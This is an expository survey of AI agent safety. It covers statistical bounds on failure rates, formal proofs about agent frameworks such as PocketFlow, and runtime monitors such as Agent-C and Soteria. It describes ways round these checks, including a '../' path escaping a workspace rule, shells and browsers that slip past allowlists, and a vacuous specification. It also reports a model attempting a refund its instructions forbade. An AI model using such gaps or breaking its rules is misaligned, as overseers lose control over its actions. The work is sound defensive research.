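To bound the failure rate over a distribution, an engineer draws prompts independently, runs the model once on each and counts the failures. The Clopper–Pearson method, published in 1934, turns that count into a bound. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the highest failure rate that would still give a 5% chance of seeing so few failures. For no failures in 1,000 samples:

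```
(1 − p)^1000 = 0.05,    so    p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003
```

The bound is about 0.3%, or roughly three divided by the number of samples. The 95% confidence level means that if engineers used this procedure many times, the true rate would exceed the bound in at most one case in twenty.

A failure rate estimated from a small sample is very uncertain, even when only one failure is observed. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) reports one violation among 409 certified configurations, pooled over five random seeds. The observed rate is 0.24%, but the corresponding upper limit is 1.4%, nearly six times as high.

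Sampling also extends BEAVER's results from single prompts to distributions of prompts. BEAVER proved 145 of Gemma's 300 privacy prompts risky, and the Clopper–Pearson interval for that share is 42.6% to 54.1%. Only the lower end is a valid bound on the share of prompts that are risky, because the count leaves out prompts that BEAVER left undecided. On secure code, Llama had 155 risky prompts and 120 undecided ones, so the true share in the sample could be from 52% to 92%.

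Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Lumos*, provide a programming language for stating the distribution precisely. In simplified form, the shop's claim might read:

```
estimateProb  0.05  1000  "Clopper-Pearson":
    complaint := sample(complaints)
    reply     := model(complaint)
toEstimate( amount in reply ≤ price of order )
```

Lumos runs the middle lines 1,000 times and returns an interval for the probability that the last line is true. A reader can see which complaints the claim covers, and a colleague can change the distribution without rewriting the statistics. Chaudhary and colleagues used Lumos to test Qwen-VL, which takes images as well as text, on driving scenes with right turns in the rain, and found that it gave safe responses at most 10% of the time. They also combined Lumos with BEAVER and found, with 95% confidence, that Qwen-3 (4B) had at least a 24% chance of revealing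 private email information under adversarial prompts.

*How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) proposes C3LLM, a method that samples whole conversations. It starts from a graph of questions intended to draw out dangerous answers, with links between questions of similar meaning. A conversation is a random walk on this graph, so the Markov chain describes the user's questions, whereas some runtime monitors learn a Markov chain from the agent's behaviour. Wang and colleagues also tried picking questions at random without following links, and adapting the questions as the conversation went on. For the worst model, the lower bound on the probability of a catastrophic response reached 70%.

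That figure applies to people trying to get dangerous answers, not to ordinary customers. It also depends on the judge, which is a ChatGPT-based system according to *How catastrophic is your LLM?*, an article on the method. The bound therefore covers only responses that this system labels catastrophic.

The main results from BEAVER, Lumos and C3LLM are all lower bounds on the probability of failure, which show that a model is unsafe. A team deciding whether to deploy an agent needs an upper bound, and getting a useful one takes many more samples.

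### From one action to a thousand

An agent may take thousands of actions, so even a 0.3% failure rate per action can make at least one failure likely. If each action fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one failure in *n* actions is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table sets *p* to the 95% upper bound on the failure rate from a test with no failures.

| Tests, all successful | Upper bound per action | At least one failure in 10 actions | In 100 | In 1,000 |
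|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.3% | 3% | 26% |
| 58,400 | 0.005% | 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% |

The bound is the failure rate at which 1,000 successes in a row have only a 5% chance, so at that rate the next 1,000 actions have a 95% chance of including at least one failure, as the first row shows. This is a worst case rather than a forecast, because the true rate may be much lower. Someone who initially considered every failure rate equally likely would, after 1,000 successes, put the chance of a failure in the next 1,000 actions at about 50%, which is still high for an agent that handles money.

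These calculations assume that the tests are independent draws from the distribution of interest, and that one action's failure does not change the chance that the next will fail. To meet the first condition, Lumos requires every tool and judge to start afresh for each sample and to behave the same way throughout. Actions within an agent run meet neither condition, because each action's result goes into the prompt for the next. If the agent misreads the refund policy at the start, it may get every later refund wrong.

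Suppose the 1,000 successful actions came from ten runs of 100 actions each. If the causes of failure usually affect a whole run, the shop has closer to ten independent observations. Ten successes in ten runs give an upper bound of 26% on the share of runs that fail, which is much less reassuring than a bound of 0.3% on the share of actions that fail.

The same dependence makes the 95% figure too pessimistic. If every failing run failed on all 100 actions, a failure rate of 0.3% per action would mean that 0.3% of runs failed. The next 1,000 actions would be ten runs, with about a 3% chance that at least one would fail. The shop can avoid guessing how failures cluster by sampling whole runs and counting each as one success or failure.

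Engineers can multiply per-turn probabilities without assuming independence if the bound on each turn holds after every possible history. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) starts from such a worst-case bound, which weakens exponentially with the number of turns. If each turn is safe with probability at least 0.99, the guarantee for 50 turns is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. The paper tightens this guarantee by grouping similar conversation states. An average over sampled prompts can't replace the worst-case bound, because the model may do much worse after some histories than others.

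Some failures come from a series of actions that are each acceptable alone. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) describes conversations that become unsafe even though a filter approves every message. Likewise, a single refund of 40 is acceptable, but thirteen of them total 520 and exceed the shop's daily limit. A test that checks each refund separately would miss this, however many samples it used.

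### When a bound stops applying

A bound can stop holding even if the model doesn't change. Suppose the shop starts selling gift cards, complaints about them soon make up 1% of all complaints, and the model gets all of those wrong. Its failure rate is now at least 1%, more than three times the bound from the original 1,000 tests. The shop can watch for new kinds of complaint, but it can't retest until it notices the change.

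Attackers choose their prompts deliberately, so random tests can miss the ones they use. If one complaint in a million tricks the model into paying, 1,000 random tests will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who finds it can send it every day. Adding hostile prompts to the tests helps only with the kinds of attack the testers included. Wadhwa and colleagues built their prompts by combining up to ten personas per task with 20 to 32 extra instructions, and their percentages assume every combination is equally likely. Moon and Varshney therefore rank guarantees for a stated distribution above the results of individual tests but below proofs that cover every action an agent could request.

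Any update to the model's weights also invalidates the bound. BEAVER's results apply only when tokens are drawn from the model's unmodified probabilities. The method needs access to those probabilities, so a shop that uses a model through a provider's interface generally can't run it and must rely on sampling. If the provider changes the model, the shop has to start testing again, and the last row of the table would require another 58,400 successful tests. For a daily refund limit, putting a check in the refund tool takes far less work. Probability bounds are more useful for rules that ordinary code can't check exactly, such as a rule against insulting customers.

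## Proofs about the software around a language model

A check in the refund tool enforces the daily limit whatever the language model requests. Moon and Varshney extend this idea from a single tool to a whole agent framework, the software that runs the agent loop and carries out the language model's requests. They leave the language model unverified and prove that the framework never carries out a forbidden action. They call this containment verification and compare it to the control rods of a nuclear reactor, which drop under gravity if active control fails. The proof uses refinement, so an Event-B user would recognise most of it.

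### The refinement conditions

Moon and Varshney describe a framework as a labelled transition system, which has five parts:

```
S     the states the framework can be in
A     the typed actions the language model can request
E     the boundary events, such as a payment, a file read or "nothing happens"
s⁰    the initial state
→     the steps: in state s, action a can produce event e and lead to state s′
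```

A boundary event is something the framework does to the outside world. A request for a refund of 600 is an action, and if the framework refuses it, the event is "nothing happens". Every action must lead to some step in every state, so the framework always has a response. The safety policy, Π(s, a, e, s′), defines which steps are acceptable. In the shop, it would allow a payment only if it fits within the day's limit.

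The proof compares an abstract system M, simple enough for a person to check by reading, with the implementation I. Both receive the same actions. A relation R connects their states, as a gluing invariant does, and a relation Q connects their events. The implementation refines the abstract system if three conditions hold:

```
R1  initial state        R relates the two initial states.
R2  step simulation      If R relates the current states, then for every step that I takes
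                         on action a, M can take a step on the same action such that
                         Q relates the two events and R relates the two new states.
R3  safety preservation  For every such pair of steps, if Π_M accepts M's step,
                         then Π_I accepts I's step.
```

In the refund example, the abstract system records the money paid and the implementation records the money left:

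```
R     paid = 500 − remaining
Q     "refund n" matches "bank transfer of n";  "nothing" matches "nothing"
Π_M   a refund of n requires    paid + n ≤ 500
Π_I   a transfer of n requires  n ≤ remaining
```

R1 holds because *paid* starts at 0 and *remaining* at 500. Suppose 120 remains and the language model requests 600. The implementation refuses, the abstract system can refuse too, and neither state changes. If the language model requests 100 instead, *remaining* falls to 20 while *paid* rises from 380 to 480, so R still holds. R3 follows from the same substitution as the earlier guard-strengthening proof.

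R2 combines two conditions that Event-B treats separately, guard strengthening and action simulation. R3 is an extra condition, needed because the policy can refer to actions and events, whereas an Event-B invariant refers only to states.

### The soundness theorem

The theorem combines refinement with a proof that the abstract system is safe:

```
if     every step of M satisfies Π_M, for every sequence of actions
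and    I refines M
then   every step of I satisfies Π_I, for every sequence of actions
```

The proof starts with any run of the implementation. R1 gives a matching initial state in the abstract system, and R2 gives a matching abstract step, with the same actions, for each step of the run in turn. These steps form a complete run of the abstract system, which is safe because the abstract system is safe for every sequence of actions. By R3, each step of the implementation's run is then safe too.

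This argument uses only the list of actions the language model produces, so it holds however the model chose them. It also holds under random sampling, because each run still produces one particular list. In Dafny, Moon and Varshney represent the language model as a method with no body, so the verifier must allow for any action of the right type. The refund proof used this same arbitrary-choice model.

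The theorem covers only the events in E. To extend it to a deployed agent, Moon and Varshney assume effect exclusivity, meaning that every effect the agent can have on the outside world corresponds to an event in the implementation's model. If the agent can also open the bank's website in a browser, a payment made there matches no event, so the theorem does not apply to it.

Dafny can't check this assumption, because it concerns everything else installed on the machine. A sandbox and restricted credentials can support it, but sandboxes have bugs too. Moon and Varshney cite Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw that allowed programs to gain extra privileges. It had existed for nearly a decade when researchers disclosed it in April 2026.

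### The PocketFlow proof

Moon and Varshney applied the theorem to PocketFlow, a framework of about 100 lines. A PocketFlow program, or flow, is a graph in which each node does a piece of work and then selects the edge that leads to the next node. The verified interface has four types of action, and the framework enforces three rules:

- The agent may read files only inside its workspace.
- It may call only tools on an allowlist.
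- It may take only a fixed number of steps.

The implementation in the theorem is still a mathematical description. To connect it to a program, Moon and Varshney wrote the loop in Dafny, proved that each method follows the description, and used Dafny's compiler to translate the loop into Python. The guarantee therefore applies to the compiled loop rather than to the original PocketFlow code. When they ran the Python on a mixture of permitted and forbidden actions, it recorded only permitted events.

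Even these simple rules need careful reading. The published lemma expresses the workspace rule as `StartsWith(path, workspace_root)`. If this compares the two as text and nothing simplifies the path first, an agent confined to `/work` could read `/work/../secrets.txt` and the lemma would still be true. The path starts with `/work`, but the two dots mean "go up one folder", so the file is outside the workspace.

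A pipeline built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 read the source code, wrote the specifications and proofs in Dafny, and repaired proofs that Dafny rejected. Moon and Varshney ran it four times on two flows, one that reads files and one that retrieves documents to answer questions. In some runs, an "information barrier" hid the source code from the model while it wrote the safety property, so that the property could not simply describe what the code already did.

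Dafny accepted every final proof, taking 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through a flow. Each run used between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens. These figures are encouraging, but they come from a very small framework and may not hold for one with dozens of action types. Moon and Varshney name LangChain, a much larger framework, as a next step.

They believe this is the first deductive verification of an agent framework. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) make a similar claim in *The LLMbda Calculus* for an interpreter that runs agents and calls the language model. They wrote it in Lean, a programming language that is also a proof assistant, and proved theorems about the interpreter itself. Which came first depends partly on what counts as a framework.

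The interpreter's main theorem is that changing the secret data doesn't change the probabilities of what an outsider sees, apart from what the outsider can learn from whether the program finishes. This is a secrecy property, which refinement can fail to preserve. Garby and colleagues use an example from CaMeL, an earlier defence that labels data by source, to explain why tracking secrets informally is risky. If the agent skips an assignment because a customer's balance is high, the variable keeps its old value and its "public" label. An email that depends on that variable can then reveal that the balance is high.

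### A rule that checked nothing

A specification is vacuous if it holds only because it demands nothing. For example, "every payment in the log went to an approved recipient" is true of a program that never writes to the log. Moon and Varshney put each specification through three gates before the final proof:

| Gate | Test | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | Dafny reads the files and checks their types | Success within 30 seconds |
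| Vacuity | The pipeline reduces the invariant to a bare minimum and empties the lemmas | Dafny rejects the proof |
| Discrimination | A language model adds a plausible mistake to the proof file | Dafny rejects the proof |

The specification is weak if Dafny still accepts a proof after the pipeline has removed most of it. Dafny would probably also accept a proof with an accidental mistake if it accepts one with a deliberate mistake.

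Every path passed all three gates, but one specification still contained a rule that checked nothing. The document-retrieval flow records each document it reads in a list, `docs_read`, and permits only documents in `allowed_docs`. The template for safety properties had no such fields. It had `tool_calls` and `allowed_tools`, which this flow did not use. In the run without the barrier, the language model could see the mismatch, and its specification left `tool_calls` empty throughout:

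```
rule to prove     every item in tool_calls is in allowed_tools
in every state    tool_calls = [ ]
```

Dafny proved the rule because every item in an empty list satisfies any condition, so the proof doesn't establish anything about which documents the agent reads. With the barrier in place, the language model had no access to the source code and used `tool_calls` to represent the documents, which made the rule meaningful but gave it a misleading name.

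The gates did not detect the problem because they damage other parts of the proof. Dafny rejected the damaged versions for reasons unrelated to documents, so the empty list did not affect the results. Moon and Varshney propose also checking that each safety rule has something to apply to in at least one reachable state. ProB could search for such a state in an Event-B model.

### What the proof takes on trust

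A machine-checked proof can still fail to protect the shop if one of the parts it relies on is wrong.

| Trusted part | How it could fail in the refund shop |
|---|---|
| The policy | It limits the daily total but lets the agent refund the same order twice |
| The relations R and Q | They match a refund of 5 pounds to a transfer of 5 pence |
| Effect exclusivity | The agent pays through the bank's website |
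| The parser and connecting code | They run part of the language model's reply before the framework checks it |
| Dafny's verifier and compiler | The compiled Python behaves differently from the Dafny code |

The proof also leaves out timing, hardware faults and concurrency, so, like the Event-B proof, it does not cover two refunds that arrive at the same time. The language model is not on the list. An engineer can inspect or test everything on the list, and none of it becomes less reliable when the provider installs a more capable model, unless the new model can find a way around the interface.

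Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, make similar assumptions about a checker that runs alongside the agent. A compiled Lean program examines each tool call before Python runs the tool. It can require, for example, that the agent send an email only to the address returned by a particular directory lookup, and at most once. Shivakumar and colleagues assume that the Python code translates policies and calls correctly, that tools have only their declared effects, and that calls arrive one at a time. The checker deducts each attempt from the quota before the tool runs, so an agent limited to one email can't retry after an apparent failure, even if the email was never sent.

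### Keeping useful work possible

A framework that refuses every request satisfies Moon and Varshney's theorem, just as a refund tool that never pays stays within its limit. Shivakumar and colleagues therefore also ask whether the agent can still do everything it could do before an administrator changed the permissions.

Surprisingly, giving an agent more permission can stop it from finishing a task. Suppose it may delete A and B once each, and the checker uses the first permission on the list that fits:

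```
before   permissions:  [one deletion of B],       [one deletion of A]
         delete A  → uses the second;    delete B  → uses the first

after    permissions:  [one deletion of A or B],  [one deletion of A]
         delete A  → uses the first;     delete B  → no permission left
```

The change also lets the agent delete A twice, which the old policy prohibited. To approve a change, Shivakumar and colleagues look for a simulation between the old and new permissions, in which every use the old list allows has a counterpart in the new one. They tested this on 51 changes they had written themselves. The checks approved all 21 that kept every workflow possible and none of the 30 that broke one.

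A proof that a new policy preserves every old workflow does not show that the policy is safe. For example, raising a limit from one email to two preserves the old workflows but also permits a second email that the user may not want. The engineer still has to prove separately that the new policy satisfies the safety rule.

### Shell commands and false statements

Containment verification gives stronger guarantees when the interface is narrower. PocketFlow can ensure that an agent calls only tools on the allowlist, but if one of those tools is a general shell, the agent can use it to delete files, upload data or start other programs. Moon and Varshney explain that the agent is then restricted only by whatever restricts the shell. The theorem remains true, but it establishes only that the agent used a permitted tool for these actions.

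A monitor cannot always tell from a command's text whether to allow it. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory over it, and uploads it again. The two upload commands are identical, but the monitor should allow only the first. A command that runs a Python script is even harder to judge, since its text may show nothing about what the script does.

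Tether instead runs each command in a temporary layer over the file system and records its system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system. It holds back network requests until a policy engine written in Lean has examined the command's effects. If the policy permits those effects, Tether keeps the file changes and forwards the requests; otherwise it discards both. In the example, copying the inventory marks the report as sensitive, so the policy rejects the second upload.

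This makes a shell easier to control, but the user has to trust more software, including the operating system's kernel, the tracing layer, the temporary file system, the network proxy and the code that works out what each command did. Sistla and colleagues used Lean to prove properties of the policy engine, but the proofs assume that this other software reports effects correctly. Tether also has to infer how data moves inside a program. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second as containing data from the first, so it can block harmless work.

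Containment verification does not cover truthfulness, because the framework's typed actions and recorded state do not determine whether a statement is true. If an agent tells a customer, "Your refund will arrive tomorrow," the framework can check who receives the message but not whether it is true. Moon and Varshney exclude deception and manipulation for the same reason, and suggest using methods that examine the language model's outputs instead.

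The shop could still extend the proof to cover some statements. For example, it could prevent the agent from writing refund confirmations and have ordinary code send one after each recorded payment. The framework could then prove that every confirmation matches a recorded payment. This works only for facts that the software records, and the agent could still make a false promise in any message it writes freely.

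### Models that stop short of the code

Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik (2025), in *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems*, model systems of several agents. A host agent receives a request, such as to create a budget and invest $1,000, and divides it into sub-tasks for other agents and tools. One model describes the host agent and has 16 properties. The other follows a sub-task through states such as "ready", "in progress" and "failed", and has 14. Three of the 30 properties, slightly simplified, are:

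```
AG( request → AF response )              every request eventually gets a response
AG( invoke(x) → validated(x) )           the host uses only validated agents and tools
AG( completed → previous = in progress ) a sub-task must run before it can complete
```

AG means "in every reachable state", and AF means "eventually, on every path". Allegrini and colleagues assume that the component that validates agents and tools works correctly. The properties also require that every call to an outside agent eventually gets a response, which the host can't guarantee without a timeout.

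Some of the properties conflict when a sub-task fails permanently. Suppose the agent that gathers market data fails and no replacement is available. Under one property, the risk calculation cannot start because it depends on that data. Under another, the host cannot reply until every sub-task has started. A third requires the host to eventually reply to every request. Taken literally, these properties mean the host cannot tell the user that the task failed unless it first makes a new plan without the blocked sub-tasks. A model checker would find the conflict if the model included such a failure.

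The models draw on protocol specifications and reference implementations, but they describe a design rather than deployed code. Allegrini and colleagues leave it to future work to derive such models from code.

*Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also verifies a description, here of a workflow that tells an agent how to approach a task. Its Lean library has three layers. The first checks that the steps connect properly, the second checks that each step will have the information it needs, and the third identifies, after a run, which step did not do what it should have.

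The middle layer uses an assumption called LLMExec, which is almost the opposite of the arbitrary-choice model:

```
arbitrary choice   the language model may request any action of the permitted type
LLMExec            if a step's preconditions hold, the language model can carry out
                   the step so that its postconditions hold
```

LLMExec assumes that the language model follows its instructions. This is reasonable for finding faults in a plan, because if a workflow would fail even when every step succeeds, the developer should fix it before running it. For example, one software-repair workflow ran each step in a separate conversation, so the step that verified the fix could not see evidence from earlier steps. But the assumption makes LLMExec unsuitable for security.

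Wang and colleagues compared three workflows that passed the check with three that failed, on each of two benchmarks and with five language models. On 50 difficult software problems, the passing workflows solved 58.27% and the failing ones 43.47%, a difference of 14.80 percentage points. On 100 questions about AI papers, the passing workflows scored 9.07 points higher.

Each group had only three workflows, so one unusually good or bad workflow could have a large effect. A repair experiment gives better evidence that the detected faults matter. Wang and colleagues let the steps in the workflow with separate conversations share one conversation, and changed nothing else. The success rate rose from 52% to 62% with GPT-5.2 and from 48% to 60% with GLM-5.

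They also used the results of failed runs to revise workflows that had passed the check, which raised the average success rate on the software problems by 7.47 points. Some of that gain may come from retrying the same problem with the test results available.

Language models wrote the preconditions and postconditions from the workflows' ordinary instructions. Wang and colleagues reviewed all 1,460 conditions in the 12 workflows and found 36 errors, but correcting them did not change which workflows passed. Lean verifies neither the translation of instructions into conditions nor the program that runs the workflow, so a passing workflow could still delete the wrong file if the language model selected it and nothing else prevented the deletion.

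## Experiments that enforce formal rules on language-model agents

A proof about an agent framework can show that a forbidden payment never goes out, but not how often the agent still finishes its task after a refusal. The agent may find a permitted way to do the same thing, give up, or repeat the request until it reaches its step limit. Researchers measure how often it finishes by running a working agent with a runtime monitor on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a method for scoring each attempt.

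### Checking a tool call against the trace

Most of these monitors follow the same steps:

1. The language model proposes a tool call, and the monitor holds it before the tool runs.
2. The monitor adds the proposed call to the end of the trace so far.
3. It evaluates each rule on the extended trace.
4. If every rule holds, the tool runs and the monitor records the result. Otherwise the monitor blocks the call and usually tells the language model why, so that the model can propose something else. Some monitors ask a person instead.

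Unlike a shield for reinforcement learning, such a monitor needs no model of the environment, because its rules refer to what the agent has already done.

Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, distinguishes an attempt from an effect, which matters when a monitor blocks a call. Suppose the rule is "no unapproved request, ever", and the monitor leaves a blocked request in the trace. No later event can remove that violation, so the monitor then blocks every call, including permitted ones. To avoid this, the monitor can evaluate the rule only on calls that ran and keep the blocked attempts in a log for auditors.

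Ferrando also proves that blocking keeps an agent's completed actions within a safety rule under four conditions. Every effect must pass through the monitor, which is the effect exclusivity assumption. The monitor must check and release calls one at a time. It must reject every call that would break the rule. A rejected call must not run, even if the monitor crashes or takes too long to answer. The last condition rules out a "fail-open" setting, in which a call goes ahead when the monitor gives no usable answer.

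### An approval rule on a five-step trace

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, write rules in a version of temporal logic that can refer to data and elapsed time as well as the order of events. One of their rules says that an agent may take a destructive action only after an approval. Here is that rule for a single run, with a stricter version underneath:

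```
generic   □ ( delete  →  ◆ approve )
bound     □ ∀x ( delete(x)  →  ◆ approve(x) )
```

□ means "at every step" and ◆ means "at this step or an earlier one". Suppose a person approves the deletion of customer record 17, and the agent then deletes two records:

| Step | Event | Generic rule | Bound rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | read(17) | holds | holds |
| 2 | approve(17) | holds | holds |
| 3 | delete(17) | holds, because of step 2 | holds, because of step 2 |
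| 4 | read(18) | holds | holds |
| 5 | delete(18) | holds, because of step 2 | fails: nobody approved 18 |

Both rules hold at steps 1, 2 and 4 because they restrict only deletions. At step 5, the earlier approval for record 17 satisfies the generic rule, which accepts an approval for any record. The bound rule requires an approval for the record being deleted, so the monitor blocks the call.

For a payment, matching the recipient alone is too weak, because the agent could get approval to pay a supplier 40 and then pay 400. Kekatos and colleagues recommend binding the approval to both the payee and the amount. That still leaves a gap, since ◆ stays true for ever once the approval has happened, and the agent could make the same payment twice. A stricter rule closes it:

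```
□ ∀p,n ( pay(p,n)  →  ● ( ¬pay(p,n)  S  approve(p,n) ) )
```

The operator ● means "at the previous step", and A S B means that B happened at some point and A has been true at every step since. Two identical payments now need two approvals, and the second approval must come after the first payment.

One of the timed rules that Kekatos and colleagues tested allows an agent to export data only within 24 hours of the user's consent. The monitor accepted an export 12 hours after consent and flagged the same export after 48 hours. The researchers wrote the logs for these tests themselves because the agent benchmarks they examined don't record times.

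Even a well-written rule depends on the events that reach the monitor. If the software that prepares the events drops the record number, the monitor can't distinguish approvals for different records, and the bound rule has the same effect as the generic one. The approval also has to come from the person because, as Ferrando points out, a language model's statement that somebody approved an action is not evidence of approval.

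### Rules written in advance

The AgentSpec language, which Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, introduced, has rules with three parts. This one, lightly simplified, concerns bank transfers:

```
trigger   a transfer
check     the recipient is not a verified family member
enforce   ask the user
```

The enforcement component can also stop the agent, carry out a predefined action, or prompt the language model to reconsider. Most of the rules depend on the proposed action and the current situation rather than the order of earlier events.

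Wang and colleagues gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions in 25 categories. The agent tried to run a program in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of them (79%). In two categories, the agent's programs turned out not to contain the intended fault. Without those categories, the share rises to 91%, which is probably the basis for the paper's claim of over 90%. Reviewers judged 58 of the flagged programs harmless and let them run. The rules were weakest on side-channel vulnerabilities, where code leaks secrets indirectly, and caught only 3 of 25.

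For household robots, the rules stopped every hazardous task in ten categories. Without them, the agent completed up to 79% of the hazardous tasks in a category. With the rules, the share of harmless tasks it completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Each check took one to three milliseconds, in runs that lasted ten seconds or more. Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from the benchmark's descriptions of risks, so the rules would probably do worse on hazards that nobody had listed.

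Agent-C concentrates on order. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, give the example of a shop whose agent must identify a customer before looking up an order. In simplified form:

```
before( get_order_details(order),
        find_user_id_by_email(email),
        the user found is the owner of the order )
```

The last line requires the identified customer to be the order's owner, so customers who verify their identity can't see someone else's purchases. Agent-C looks up the owner in the shop's records because the trace may not contain it.

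Agent-C turns the rule and the trace into a logical formula and passes it to a solver while the language model is still writing the tool call. If the call would break the rule, Agent-C makes the model write a different one. With an open-weight model, Agent-C can check a half-written call and replace a single argument. Commercial providers don't reveal the probabilities this requires, so with their models Agent-C resamples the whole call.

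Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a set of simulated conversations with customers of a shop and an airline. In one, a customer demands a refund to a PayPal account instead of the credit card used for the purchase. Without a monitor, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to issue the refund, although its instructions prohibited it. Agent-C refused and passed the case to a person. Across the tests, Sonnet's compliance with the shop's and airline's rules rose from 77.4% without Agent-C to 100% with it, and its success rate rose from 71.8% to 75.2%.

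A monitor can raise the success rate because its feedback may steer the agent towards a step it skipped, such as asking for the customer's email address. The scoring also favours monitored agents, because a task counts as a success only if the agent completes it without breaking any rule.

### Predicting trouble from past runs

A rule may trigger too late to be useful. Suppose a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes with the stove on. After nine minutes away, it has not broken the rule, but it may be too far to return in time.

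ProbGuard (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) estimates the risk in advance. An engineer chooses a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is a state. ProbGuard counts how often recorded runs moved from one state to another and turns the counts into a Markov chain, a table of the probability of each move between states. It adds a small amount to the count for every possible move, so that a move missing from the records doesn't get a probability of zero.

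In a toy version, a robot that is in the kitchen with the stove on either turns it off (probability 0.8) or walks away (0.2). Once away, it either comes back (0.7) or stays away too long (0.3). Let *k* be the probability of staying safe from the kitchen and *a* the probability from elsewhere:

```
k = 0.8 + 0.2·a
a = 0.7·k
so  k = 0.8 / 0.86 ≈ 0.93   and   a ≈ 0.65
```

If the engineer sets the threshold at 0.8, the monitor intervenes as soon as the robot leaves the kitchen, well before the robot breaks the rule.

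In tests with household agents, ProbGuard reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.4% when it prompted the agent again if the risk was too high, and the agent completed 80.4% as many tasks as before. The strictest setting, which halted the agent, reduced unsafe behaviour by 93.6% but reduced task completion further. In driving simulations, ProbGuard predicted collisions and traffic offences up to 15.8 seconds ahead at a threshold that caused no false alarms. It added less than 50 milliseconds of delay for household agents and about 100 milliseconds for driving.

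The probabilities describe the agent that produced the recorded runs. If the provider replaces the language model, the robot may walk away from the stove more often, so the engineer has to collect new runs before relying on the predictions but can leave the approval rule unchanged.

### Verifying a plan before running it

Blocking a bad tool call can leave an agent stuck halfway through a task. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) tries to prevent this by having a language model write a plan first. The plan is a set of states connected by tool calls, with guards that determine which branch to take, so it looks a little like an Event-B machine. Dafny then checks that each call meets the tool's preconditions, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every path through it follows the policy.

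In one example, an airline allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking, but only if the passenger has not yet flown any of the flights. A plan looks up the reservation, checks the time since booking and cancels. Dafny rejects this plan before the agent acts on the reservation, because no step checks whether the passenger has flown. The planner then receives the error and has up to eight attempts to produce a better plan.

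The agent can still depart from a verified plan, so Soteria also checks every tool call as it happens. When it blocks a call, it shows the agent the plan's remaining steps.

He et al. ran 207 tasks with four language models. No run with Soteria broke a rule, and the success rate rose for every model on every benchmark. To find out which part of Soteria was responsible, they added its parts one at a time on the airline tasks, using GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash.

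| Configuration | Runs that followed every rule | Tasks completed | Completed without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 74% / 54% | 54% / 58% | 44% / 32% |
| Plus verification | 80% / 56% | 56% / 56% | 46% / 32% |
| Plus reusable sub-plans | 80% / 58% | 54% / 62% | 50% / 38% |
| Plus the runtime monitor | 100% / 100% | 60% / 62% | 60% / 62% |

Verifying the plan had surprisingly little effect by itself, whereas the runtime monitor eliminated the violations. With Gemini, adding the monitor kept the share of completed tasks at 62%, and those tasks no longer involved violations. A team that can use only one of the two should probably choose the monitor.

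Planning also raised the average cost on the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini from 3 cents to 12.5 cents, because Soteria made a new plan after each message from the customer. On Toolathlon, whose long file-handling and document-editing tasks need only one plan, the cost with Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 97 cents to 43 cents.

### Deriving the rules from the user's instruction

AgentSpec, Agent-C and Soteria need someone to write or check the rules for each application. In *RefineAct*, which Batole, Khomh and Rajan (2026) present as an application of refinement, a language model instead derives a specification from each instruction. A second step breaks the goal down into tool calls with preconditions and postconditions, and a checker written in the logic language Prolog enforces these conditions.

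For the instruction "Transfer $500 to Alice if my balance exceeds $1000", the published plan amounts to this:

```
step 1   check the balance       needs: nothing
                                 establishes: balance known
step 2   transfer 500 to Alice   needs: balance known, user's confirmation
                                 establishes: transfer complete
```

The checker stops the agent from making the transfer before checking the balance, but it no longer enforces the $1,000 condition. If the account held $600, checking the balance would satisfy the precondition, and only the user's confirmation could prevent the transfer. In Event-B, an engineer would have had to prove guard strengthening for step 2, and the proof would have failed.

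On 144 tasks, RefineAct reduced the share of runs with a safety failure from 77% to 39%. The average helpfulness score rose from 1.0 to 1.9 out of 3. The checker sent back 27% of the agent's proposed actions for changes, mostly because the agent had skipped a step, and rejected fewer than 1% outright.

These results are weaker evidence than they look. OpenAI's o1 wrote the plans, and it is a stronger model than the GPT-4o-mini used for the unmonitored agent, so some of the improvement may come from the plans rather than the checks. The paper is also inconsistent about which model ran the monitored agent. When an action needed the user's confirmation, the checker itself added the confirmation to the agent's history, so the experiment doesn't show how often a real user would have agreed. After three failed attempts to correct a blocked action, the agent may go ahead with its last proposal,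 so RefineAct doesn't guarantee that the agent follows the rules.

### Comparing the results

The table gives the main figures with and without each monitor. For Agent-C and Soteria, the violation rate is 100% minus the published compliance rate.

| Monitor | Test | Violations | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | Household robot | up to 79% → 0% of hazardous tasks, by category | 58.6% → 54.3% of harmless tasks |
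| Agent-C | Customer service, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22.6% → 0% | 71.8% → 75.2% |
| Agent-C | Customer service, GPT-5 | 16.3% → 0% | 66.1% → 70.6% |
| ProbGuard | Household robot, prompting again | 65.4% fewer | 19.6% fewer tasks completed |
| Soteria | Airline, Claude Opus 4.6 | 18.0% → 0% | 52.0% → 88.0% |
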